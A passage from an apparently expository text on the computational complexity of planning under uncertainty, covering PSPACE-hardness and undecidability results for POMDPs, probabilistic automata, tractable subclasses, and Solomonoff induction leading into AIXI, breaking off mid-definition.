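A policy for *t* steps is a tree. It has a first action at the top, and below that a complete policy for the remaining *t* − 1 steps for each possible observation. If *N*ₜ is the number of such trees, then

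$$N_t = |A| \cdot N_{t-1}^{\,|\Omega|}$$

With three actions and two observations, the numbers grow as follows.

| Steps | Decision points in each tree | Number of trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 3⁷ = 2,187 |
| 5 | 31 | 3³¹, about 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3¹⁰²³, about 10⁴⁸⁸ |

Many of these trees differ only in what the assistant does after deleting a file, and those later actions don't affect the reward. In a general POMDP, the choice at every decision point can affect the reward.

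A problem with many policies can still be easy, since a good method may never look at most of them. A tree's expected reward is the average of its rewards from each starting state, weighted by the agent's credences, so with two hidden states it plots as a straight line against the agent's credence in one of them. Only trees whose lines are highest at some credence are worth keeping, which leaves five of the 27 two-step trees in the original tiger problem. Kaelbling and colleagues found that many trees can often be discarded this way. But they also report that NP would equal RP if there were a method whose running time at each step was always polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of trees worth keeping. RP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time program can answer using coin tosses, erring only when the correct answer is yes, and then at most half the time.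 Few complexity theorists expect the two classes to be equal.

### Turning a formula into a planning problem

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves the central theorem. When the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a POMDP has a policy that achieves a given expected reward.

The proof starts from a PSPACE-complete game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a quantified formula. The formula has the form "there is an *x*₁ such that for all *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ such that ...", followed by a list of clauses that must all be true. It is true if the "exists" player can always satisfy every clause. In the planning problem, the agent sets the "exists" variables, a fair coin sets the "for all" variables, and the agent sees the results of the coin flips.

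If the state recorded the value of every variable, *n* variables would require 2ⁿ states, and just listing them would take exponential time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis avoid this by testing a single clause. Before the game begins, chance picks one of the *m* clauses at random, and the agent never learns which. The state records only the test clause, which variable is set next, and whether the values so far have satisfied that clause, so roughly 2*mn* states are enough. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the test clause is true and 0 otherwise.

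Because the agent does not know which clause it must satisfy, it has to try to satisfy them all. If the quantified formula is true, the agent can follow a winning strategy and succeed with certainty. If the formula is false, then for every policy there is some run of coin tosses that leaves at least one clause false. With *u* "for all" variables, that run has a probability of 2⁻ᵘ, and the false clause is the test clause with a probability of at least 1/*m*. So the agent's chance of success is at most

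$$1 - \frac{1}{m\,2^{u}}$$

and certain success is possible exactly when the formula is true.

For example, the formula "there is an *x* such that for all *y*: (*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*)" is false, because giving *y* the same value as *x* always makes one of the clauses false. The agent sets *x*, the coin sets *y*, and there are four equally likely combinations of test clause and coin toss.

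| Test clause | *y* | Result if the agent makes *x* true | Result if the agent makes *x* false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x* or *y* | true | success | success |
| *x* or *y* | false | success | failure |
| not *x* or not *y* | true | failure | success |
| not *x* or not *y* | false | success | success |

Either choice succeeds with probability 3/4, which matches the bound for two clauses and one coin toss. If the coin were tossed first, the agent could always succeed by giving *x* the opposite value to *y*, and accordingly the formula "for all *y* there is an *x* ..." is true. The agent could also always succeed if it saw the test clause, by making *x* true for the first clause and false for the second. The proof would therefore fail if the test clause were visible, because the agent could always succeed even when the formula is false.

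Giving the agent the option to decline to play makes its first action reveal whether the formula is true. If it declines, it receives a fixed reward of 1 − 1/(*m*2ᵘ⁺¹), halfway between certain success and the best possible result for a false formula. It should therefore play if the formula is true and decline if it is false. In the example, the fixed reward is 7/8, so the agent should decline. An agent that always met the exact standard would thus solve every problem in PSPACE with its first action.

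The construction is small enough to count as a reduction. In an *Erratum*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis give the horizon as 2*n* + 2 for *n* variables, so it grows linearly with the number of variables.

The agent can easily track its beliefs in this game. It starts with equal credence in each clause, and after each move it notes which clauses are now true. Planning is hard because the set of unsatisfied clauses can develop in exponentially many ways, and whether a move is good depends on all of them. In the file problem, by contrast, the lead summarizes everything the assistant has heard, and after *k* questions it has at most *k* + 1 possible values.

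### Why polynomial memory is enough

The other half of the theorem is that the problem is in PSPACE. A program can find the best expected reward with a depth-first search. It tries each action in the current belief state, computes the new belief state for each possible observation, and repeats the procedure from there with one fewer step. It keeps the best total so far and erases the rest, so it never stores more than one branch. With three actions and two observations, a ten-step problem has at most 6¹⁰ branches, or about 60 million. That is far fewer than the 10⁴⁸⁸ trees it would otherwise have to compare, but a fifty-step problem can have about 10³⁹ branches.

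*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano and colleagues, 2026) uses a search of this kind for an agent that has only a list of possible starting states, with no prior over them, and wants the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. Such an agent may need to choose at random. For example, an assistant that had to delete a file immediately could guard against the worst case only by tossing a coin, since either fixed choice would certainly be wrong for one of the two starting states. Brice and colleagues prove that an agent with *n* possible starting states never has to randomize among more than *n* fixed policies, and that the problem remains PSPACE-complete. A designer who plans for the worst case because they distrust priors therefore faces the same class of difficulty.

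### When the agent sees everything, or nothing

If the agent can see the state, the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. It can then work backward from the last step, a method called value iteration:

$$V_t(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big]$$

A small example comes from Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. An agent on a beach wants to build a sand castle. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, or 1/2 if there is a moat. An attempt to dig a moat succeeds with probability 1/2, and a failed attempt to build the castle destroys an existing moat half the time. These are the chances of having a castle by the end:

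| Steps left | No moat, dig first | No moat, build first | Moat, build first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.578 | 0.781 |

With three steps left and no moat, the agent should start building, but the advantage over not building is small. Each row depends only on the row above it, so doubling the number of steps doubles the number of rows. For a fully observed problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, value iteration takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in seconds.

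Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that fully observed problems are complete for P, so they can be solved in polynomial time, but spreading the work over many processors probably cannot speed them up dramatically. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete if the agent receives no observations. Its policy is then a list of *k* actions, which is short enough to write down and check. An agent with observations can do at least as well as one without them, but its best policy is probably harder to find, because a policy that responds to observations has exponentially many branches.

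Planning can be hard even with full observation if the number of steps is very large. A horizon of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but value iteration needs a million rounds. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, proved that finding the best first action is EXP-complete when the horizon is given in binary, settling a question open since 1987. This is less serious in practice than it sounds, because computers can run a million rounds. But the result also applies to POMDPs, since fully observed problems are a special case of them, so exact planning in POMDPs with binary horizons provably takes more than polynomial time. Brice and colleagues know of no result that establishes its exact complexity.

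### Policies worked out in advance

An agent's designers could search for its policy before it acts, for as long as they liked, and install the result. Training a neural network is roughly an attempt to do this. But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even after unlimited precomputation, an agent that can use only polynomial time and memory while acting most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy for every POMDP.

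A variant of the formula game illustrates the idea. With ten variables, there are 960 different clauses that join three variables, each of which may be negated. The game randomly picks one of the 960 as the test clause, without telling the agent which. A coin toss for each clause then decides whether it is in the formula, and the agent sees all 960 results. The agent sets the ten variables and succeeds if the test clause is true or is not in the formula. Instead of playing, it may take a reward of 1 − 1/1,920. As before, it should play exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

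This world has only about two million states, and the designers know all of its rules in advance. But they do not know which of the 2⁹⁶⁰ (about 10²⁸⁹) possible formulas the agent will see, and an optimal policy has to respond correctly to each one. With ten variables, the agent can try every assignment after it sees the formula. With *n* variables, a policy of polynomial size that acted in polynomial time would be a compact 3-SAT solver for every formula on *n* variables. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, describes such solvers as unlikely to exist. Their existence would not by itself imply that P equals NP, because building them might take exponential time.

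If they do not exist, no amount of training can produce networks of polynomial size and speed that act optimally in all worlds of this kind. An agent that can think for longer before some actions escapes this limit only if its thinking time grows faster than any polynomial. The result does not rule out trained policies that do well. In the game with ten variables, the formula has so many clauses that the probability of it being satisfiable is below 10⁻³³. An agent that always declines falls short of the optimum by less than 10⁻³⁶ units of reward, but it still fails the exact standard.

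### Worlds too large to list

So far the input has listed every state, which can be very wasteful. In Liberatore's example, ten coins and the ten actions of tossing them take a few lines to describe, but a full list has 1,024 states and more than ten million transition probabilities. For an assistant whose world contains 300 independent yes-or-no facts, the list would have about 10⁹⁰ states. A method that runs in time polynomial in the length of such a list is useless, and Liberatore points out that it looks efficient only because the list is so long.

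A compact description gives rules for how each action changes each fact. The sand castle world has two facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, and Littman and colleagues describe each action by a small decision tree for each fact. Planning in a world described this way can be hard even if the agent sees all of it. The formula game no longer needs a secret test clause, since *n* facts can record the values of all *n* variables. The agent and the coin take turns in full view, and the agent receives its reward if every clause is true at the end. The agent can again be certain of success exactly when the quantified formula is true. Littman and colleagues report that fully observed planning with compact descriptions is PSPACE-complete for a polynomial number of steps. The efficiency of value iteration is therefore of little help in a large world, even to an agent that observes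 the full state.

Such an agent also cannot always store the best policy, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Under the assumption that it does not, Liberatore proves that some compactly described, fully observed worlds have no optimal policy of polynomial size, even when policies are represented as circuits. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE, and it collapses if all the classes above some level are equal. The storage result does not follow from the difficulty of finding the policy, because a short answer can also be hard to find. For example, the answer to a halting question is a single bit, but no program can find it in every case.

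One alternative is to look only for the best plan that is short enough to write down. Littman and colleagues argue that this is the more practical question, because a good plan hardly matters if nobody could ever express it. When plans are fixed sequences of actions, deciding whether any of them is good enough is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP is the class of questions that a machine could answer by guessing a solution and checking it with a device that answers majority questions (those in PP). This class lies inside PSPACE, so the restriction probably makes the task easier, but the task is still at least as hard as anything in NP or PP.

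The table shows how the difficulty depends on the description, the observations and the horizon. "Few" steps means that the number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of the description.

| How the input describes the world | What the agent sees | Steps | Complete for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State by state | Everything | Few | P |
| State by state | Nothing | Few | NP |
| State by state | Part of the state | Few | PSPACE |
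| State by state | Everything | Exponentially many | EXP |
| Compactly | Everything | Few | PSPACE |
| Compactly | Everything | No limit | EXP |
| Compactly | Part of the state | Exponentially many | Exponential space |

The last class contains every problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory, including everything in EXP. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) call problems complete for NP, NP^PP or PSPACE "probably intractable", and problems complete for EXP or anything harder "provably intractable". If P equals PSPACE, the first group can be solved in polynomial time, but the second group still cannot.

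Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) make a broader claim in a later version, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*. They write that an optimal policy provably cannot be computed in polynomial time when the state is hidden or the description is very succinct. This is clearly true if the agent must write out its policy as a tree, since the tree for ten steps and two possible observations already has 1,023 decision points. It is not known to be true if the agent only has to choose the best first action in a POMDP with few steps, a problem that could still be solvable in polynomial time if P equals PSPACE.

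All the provably intractable cases in the table allow plans that run for exponentially many steps. With 100 yes-or-no facts, such a plan can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. For an agent that acts for a realistic length of time, the argument against exact planning depends on the conjecture that P and PSPACE differ.

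## Planning without a fixed end

The case against exact planning no longer depends on a conjecture when an agent's work has no last step. An infinite-horizon POMDP has finite sets of states, actions and observations, as before, but its rewards continue forever. A program therefore cannot work backward from a final step or search the full depth of the tree.

A best policy may not exist. Suppose the assistant with two files can ask questions without penalty and has no deadline. Waiting for a lead of four is then better than waiting for three, five is better than four, and the value approaches 10 without reaching it. An assistant that asks forever never deletes anything and gets 0. Every policy therefore has a better one, so no agent could meet the exact standard, however much it could compute. The theorems avoid this problem because they concern only whether some policy's value exceeds a given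 number.

### What no program can decide

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999, with a fuller version in 2003, that no program can correctly decide for every infinite-horizon POMDP whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. Their result covers several ways of scoring an endless run, including discounted reward, in which a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

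| What the agent maximizes | Can a program always decide whether some policy beats a threshold? | Can a program always approximate the best value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of ever reaching a goal | No | No |
| Total reward | No | No |
| Long-run average reward per step | No | No |
| Probability of avoiding a bad state forever | No | Yes |
| Discounted reward | No | Yes |

The last column matters more for real agents, for which an approximation would often be enough. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states that approximation is impossible for reaching a goal but possible for avoiding a bad state or for discounted reward. Total reward is as hard as reaching a goal, because with a single reward of 1 at the goal, the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching it. For the long-run average, *The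 Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) also traces the impossibility of approximation to Madani, Hanks and Condon.

A program can decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1, since it only has to track which states are possible, and *n* states have only finitely many subsets. But no program can always decide whether there are policies that reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

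### A plan as a word

The proof uses worlds in which the agent learns nothing as it goes. A probabilistic finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. It accepts the word if it ends in a state designated as accepting. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013) describes such an automaton as a POMDP with a single observation, in which the letters are the actions. Because the observation never varies, it gives the agent no information to react to, so the agent's plan is a word.

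Deciding whether some plan succeeds with probability above 1/2 is then the same as deciding whether the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. This is the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, and it is undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs. The first is by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, from 1969, though nearly everyone credits it to Azaria Paz's 1971 monograph. The proof that also rules out approximation is by Condon and Richard Lipton, from 1989.

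### Checking a computation with coins

Condon and Lipton start from a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose only memory is its current state and two counters, each of which can hold any whole number. At each step it checks which counters are zero and changes each by at most one. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can carry out any computation, so no program can decide which of them halt.

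The agent's plan is to write out the record of a machine's run from the start until it halts, with each counter value written as that many identical letters. The automaton has to accept genuine records and reject false ones. It can easily check the format and whether each move follows the rules. It can't directly check that each counter value follows correctly from the one before, because the values can be in the millions and the automaton has a fixed number of states.

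To check that a row of *i* letters is as long as a row of *j* letters, the automaton instead tosses four coins as it reads and records only whether each has ever come up tails. The table gives the probability that each coin comes up heads every time.

| Coin | Number of tosses | Both rows have 10 letters | Rows of 10 and 22 letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 2*i* | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Orange | 2*j* | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁴ |
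| Blue | *i* + *j* | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³² |
| Green | *i* + *j* | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³² |

If only the red or orange coin has an unbroken run of heads, the verdict is "different". If only the blue or green coin has one, the verdict is "same". Almost always there is no verdict. When the rows are equally long, the two verdicts are equally likely. With rows of 10 and 22, "different" is about 2,048 times as likely as "same". The automaton also tracks the difference in length modulo 12, which exposes any mismatch smaller than 12, so the coin test only needs to detect mismatches of 12 or more. With a small adjustment, the same test works when a counter should have gone up or down by one.

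A record counts as correct if every comparison comes out "same", and as incorrect if every comparison comes out "different". The two results are equally likely for a genuine record, but "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct" for a false one. Both results are extremely rare, so the plan has to repeat the record until one of them happens. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" result, but rejects if it gets ten "incorrect" results first. If a genuine record is repeated often enough, the automaton wrongly rejects it about once in 1,024 times. It accepts a false record at most about 0.5% of the time.

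So if the machine halts, some plan succeeds with probability above 99%, and if it runs forever, no plan succeeds with probability above 1%. The successful plans are very long. Rote estimates that a run of *m* steps needs about 5 × 4^(*m*²) repetitions, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for ten steps.

Changing the numbers in the construction can make the gap as wide as one likes. A program that could always estimate the best probability of success to within a fixed error smaller than 1/2 could therefore be used to solve the halting problem. So no program can guarantee a smaller error than one that always answers "1/2", which is never off by more than 1/2.

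The agent's first action can also depend on whether the machine halts. Suppose the agent may decline to play and take a sure reward of 1/2. It should play if the machine halts and decline if it doesn't, and the wrong choice loses almost 1/2 out of a possible reward of 1. Any program that makes this choice gets it wrong for some machine. Without discounting, then, no program can do even epsilon-optimal planning, which only has to come within a margin epsilon of the best value.

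Restricting the agent to policies with finite memory doesn't make the problem decidable. Chatterjee and Chmelík note that the undecidability results for automata carry over to such agents, and the successful plans in the proof are already finite words. The best value is still limit computable. A program can go through longer and longer plans and keep the highest probability of success it has found. For long-run averages, it can go through finite-memory policies, since Asadi and colleagues report that some of these always come arbitrarily close to the best value. Neither search gives a bound on how much better the next plan or policy might be.

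### Seven hidden states

The automata in this proof have many states because they have to contain the rules of the two-counter machine. Nasu and Honda's approach, which Rote condenses to about three pages, gives much smaller ones. It starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is to decide, given a list of pairs of strings, whether one can choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first strings joined together spell the same text as the second strings. With the pairs (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), the sequence first, third, second, third makes both sides spell 101110011. No program can solve all such puzzles, because one can design the pairs so that they match only by spelling out the record of a computation that halts.

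An automaton with just two states, 0 and 1, can store a text of any length as a probability. It starts in state 0. Each time it reads a digit, it tosses a coin, and on heads it moves to the state with that digit's name. If it reads the text 101 from the last digit to the first, its probability of being in state 1 goes from 1/2 to 1/4 to 5/8, and 5/8 is 0.101 in binary. (An extra 1 after every digit keeps zeros at the end of a text from going unnoticed.)

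Let φ be this probability for the text on the first side of the puzzle and ψ the probability for the second. A larger automaton can test whether they are equal. Half the time, it runs one small automaton for each side and accepts if both end in state 1. A quarter of the time, it runs two copies for the first side and accepts unless both end in state 1, and in the remaining quarter it does the same for the second side. Its total probability of accepting is

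$$\tfrac{1}{2}\varphi\psi + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-\varphi^2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-\psi^2) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}(\varphi - \psi)^2$$

which reaches 1/2 only if the two texts are the same. The first and third pairs alone give 1011 and 10111, a near miss, and the probability falls short of 1/2 by only 1/4,096. Other near misses come much closer, so this construction says nothing about approximation. A small change to the automaton turns the question into whether it accepts any word with probability above 1/4, and the whole construction then needs 15 states.

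Rote then fixes the automaton, with 11 states and 53 letters, so that only the starting probabilities vary. The automaton acts as a universal machine, one that can run any program, and the digits of the starting probabilities encode the program. The later Rote (2024), *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, reduces this to 7 states and 5 letters.

For a planner, this is a world with seven hidden states and five actions. Its designers know every transition probability, and only the agent's prior over the seven states changes from one problem to the next. Still, no program can tell for every prior whether some plan has a better chance of success than the threshold. This result requires priors with arbitrarily many digits, because an agent that rounded its credences to a fixed number of digits could face only finitely many of these problems.

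### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and 1, everything that happens after the first *N* steps is worth at most

$$\sum_{t=N}^{\infty} \gamma^t = \frac{\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

If γ is 0.95 and *N* is 149, this comes to 0.0096. An agent that plans perfectly for 149 steps and then acts at random gets within 0.01 of the best possible value, on a scale that goes up to 20. Planning for 149 steps is a finite-horizon problem, so a program can solve it given enough time. The difficulty is the time required, because with two possible observations, a policy for 149 steps has about 7 × 10⁴⁴ decision points.

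| Discount factor | Margin of error | Steps to plan | Decision points with two observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 149 | 7 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 194 | 3 × 10⁵⁸ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 917 | 10²⁷⁶ |

A depth-first search doesn't have to store the whole tree, but with three actions it would go through about 10¹¹⁶ branches to plan 149 steps. Discounting also changes the agent's goal. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.6% of its size, so a principal who cares about that reward as much as about one today has a different utility function from the agent's.

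Exact planning is uncomputable even with discounting. Suppose the agent can end its plan with a "stop" action, which gives a reward of 3 if the automaton is in an accepting state and −1 otherwise. If the automaton accepts the word so far with probability *p*, the expected reward for stopping is 4*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* > 1/4. Discounting shrinks this amount but can't change its sign, and never stopping is worth 0. The best value is therefore above 0 exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/4, and no program can decide in general whether such a word exists.

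Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, describe the discounted threshold problem as undecidable but recursively enumerable, which means that a program can confirm every "yes". If the best value is above the threshold, the program will confirm this after searching far enough ahead, but it will run forever if the two are exactly equal. The problem is also undecidable for an agent that maximizes its average over the worst outcomes, say the worst 5%, rather than all outcomes. Nobody knows whether it is decidable for an agent that subtracts a penalty for variance.

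A variant of Turing's argument shows that no program always finds a best first action, even if it may choose either of two equally good actions and so doesn't have to recognize ties. Suppose a program A always found one. For any program *p*, build a world with two doors. Behind the left door is a stopping game like the one above, with a value above 0 if *p*, run on its own text, halts with the output "left", and a value of exactly 0 otherwise. Behind the right door is the same kind of game for the output "right". Now let D be the program that takes the text of *p*, works out which door A would open in this world, and outputs the other one. When D runs on its own text, the door that A opens in the world built for D is worth 0 and the other is worth more, so A has made a mistake. The difference in value may be very small, and an agent that only has to come within 0.01 of the best value can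 look far enough ahead to choose a door.

### Worlds where planning is computable

All the undecidability proofs above rely on coin tosses that the agent never sees. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study POMDPs in which such hidden randomness cannot build up.

One such class is the revealing POMDPs, in which the agent has some chance, however small, of getting a signal that identifies the state with certainty whenever the world enters one. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports either the exact value or nothing. The file problem is not revealing, because the principal's answers are never more than 85% reliable. It would be revealing if every step had even a 1% chance of a conclusive signal. After each such signal, the agent can forget everything that came before, so its uncertainty cannot accumulate indefinitely.

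For this class, *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how to approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to any precision in exponential time. The 2026 paper does the same for long-run average reward and proves that the problem is EXP-complete, even if the answer may be off by any fixed amount below 1/2. The condition therefore makes planning possible but not practical, because this approximation provably takes more than polynomial time.

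The file problem belongs to Fijalkow and colleagues' class of posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The number of states the agent considers possible therefore never grows, and once it knows the current state, it knows every later one. The file problem qualifies because the right answer stays the same while the assistant asks about the files. The two-state automaton that stores a text does not qualify, because an unseen coin decides whether its state changes.

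Fijalkow and colleagues prove that a program can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in any posterior-deterministic POMDP to any precision. The program expands a tree of belief states and keeps an upper and a lower bound on that probability. The bounds converge because an agent that stays long enough in one part of the world either can use its observations to tell the possible states apart with ever greater confidence or can reach only finitely many belief states there. The program always finishes, but the theorem sets no limit on how long it takes.

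This class also covers an agent that sees the state of the world but doesn't know which of several sets of rules the world follows, as long as it has a prior over them and the rules never change. One example is an assistant that can see everything except which of ten fixed goals its principal has. If the goal could shift at random without any sign, the guarantee would no longer apply.

Without a prior, the agent has to plan for the worst of the possible environments. Brice and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete in general over a fixed number of steps. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same fixed-step problem is NP-complete if the agent observes nothing in any environment, or if every environment is deterministic.

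They also show that the revealing condition helps little over a fixed number of steps, where planning is still PSPACE-hard. Their proof takes a formula game and lets the agent see the true state half the time. The agent may still never see the state during the game, so to be certain of success it needs a strategy that would win without seeing it. Planning becomes easier if the agent sees either the exact state or nothing at all, as with the sensor. The agent then has only the last state it saw and how long ago that was to base its actions on, which makes a policy short enough to write down, and the problem is NP-complete.

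## Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the planning problems above, the agent starts with a description of its world that includes the states, the transition probabilities and the prior over them. A general-purpose assistant would often lack this description and have to learn the rules from experience. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for this situation that gives some probability to every pattern a computer could generate. In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, the agent that maximizes expected reward under a version of that prior. AIXI is an exact maximizer with very few built-in assumptions about the world, but no computer can run it or compute Solomonoff's prior.

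### A prior over programs

Take a universal machine *U*, which can run any program, and feed it a program made of coin tosses. The Solomonoff prior of a string of bits *x* is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write it as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

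where |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits. If a program already prints *x*, longer programs that merely extend it do not count again.

A program that prints zeros forever might be 50 bits long, in which case a string of a million zeros has a prior of at least 2⁻⁵⁰. A typical string of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so its prior is roughly 2 to the power of −1,000,000. To predict the next bit after *x*, one divides the prior of the longer string by the prior of the shorter one:

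$$M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

Some programs print *x* and then run forever without printing anything else, so the predictions for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than 1, though one can rescale them.

The prior can also be defined as a weighted average of probabilistic sources, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Each source ν has weight 2^(−*K*(ν)), where *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program for it. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes.

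### The prediction guarantee

A standard way to score a predictor is by its loss in bits. If the predictor gave probability *q* to the bit that came next, its loss on that bit is −log₂ *q*, which is 1 bit when *q* is 50% and about 0.15 bits when *q* is 90%. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, the losses add up to −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string.

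Suppose a program of *K* bits prints the entire sequence. It contributes 2⁻ᴷ to the prior of every beginning of that sequence, however long, so

$$-\log_2 M(x_1 \dots x_n) \le K \quad \text{for every } n.$$

If *K* is 100, the predictor loses at most 100 bits in total, even if the sequence never ends. It can therefore give the correct next bit a probability of 50% or less at most 100 times.

For a probabilistic source μ, the mixture loses at most *K*(μ) bits more than a predictor that knew μ from the start. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, also state that the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most proportional to *K*(μ), no matter how many predictions there are. If *K*(μ) is 100, the mixture is off by ten percentage points or more on fewer than 3,500 steps on average.

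The guarantee covers only sequences with a computable source. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls this restriction a real inductive assumption, since nobody has shown that nature generates only such sequences.

### Approaching the prior from below

A program can approximate *M*(*x*) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−|*p*|) to a running total whenever a program *p* finishes printing *x*. The total never falls, and it converges to *M*(*x*). But the approximating program can't compute how close the total is to *M*(*x*), because a program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may still print *x* later.

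Estimates of predictions don't even rise steadily. Suppose the programs found so far give *x*1 a total of 0.003 and *x*0 a total of 0.001, so that the estimated probability of a 1 is 75%. Then a seven-bit program that had produced no output until now prints *x*0 and adds about 0.008 to the total for *x*0. The estimated probability of a 1 drops to about 25%, and a later discovery could raise it again. The predictions are limit computable, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

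Here no program can compute the prior itself. In the section on exact inference, a program could sample from the agent's prior, and only the update was uncomputable.

### No computable predictor is universal

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. He required a method that a machine could carry out and that would eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no such method exists.

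The proof builds a sequence to defeat the predictor. At each step, the next bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below 50%, and 0 otherwise. Laplace's rule is an old and simple example of a predictor. After *n* bits with *k* ones, it gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next bit is 1.

| Step | Laplace's probability for a 1 | Next bit | Loss in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
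| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

Laplace's rule loses about 103 bits on the first 100 steps of the alternating sequence 010101... and at least one more bit on every step after that. If a 20-bit program prints this sequence, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss on it never exceeds 20 bits.

For any computable predictor, a program can generate an adversarial sequence by running the predictor and always writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 50%. The predictor's total loss on this sequence grows without limit. But the sequence is computable, so the universal mixture's total loss on it is bounded. If the mixture were computable, its loss on its own adversarial sequence would be both bounded and unbounded, which is a contradiction, so no computable predictor is universal.

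A designer could add the alternating pattern to Laplace's rule, but the improved predictor would also have an adversarial sequence. In 2006, Shane Legg used this to derive a lower bound on a predictor's size. A program for the adversarial sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short routine that picks the bit the predictor gives the lower probability, so it is barely longer than the predictor. So a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must be about *n* bits long or longer. In 1985, the statistician Philip Dawid used the same kind of sequence to show that no computable forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, events it gives a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. On the adversarial sequence, a 1 follows every forecast below 50% and a 0 follows every other forecast.

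Allowing predictors that are only limit computable, as Solomonoff's is, does not avoid the problem. Sterkenburg points out that the argument can be repeated one level up, against any predictor that is supposed to be universal for the limit-computable ones. A practical objection is that a person who uses a limit-computable predictor has to stop at some point and act on the current guess. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which has an adversarial sequence. If no program could make that decision, a machine could not use the predictor.

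### AIXI

An agent that acts needs hypotheses about how the world responds to it. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment program that takes in actions and puts out percepts, where a percept *x*ₜ is an observation together with a reward *r*ₜ. If ν(*x*₁…*x*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ) is the probability that environment ν produces these percepts in response to these actions, AIXI's beliefs are the mixture

$$\xi(x_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

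and with a lifetime of *m* steps, its action at step *t* is

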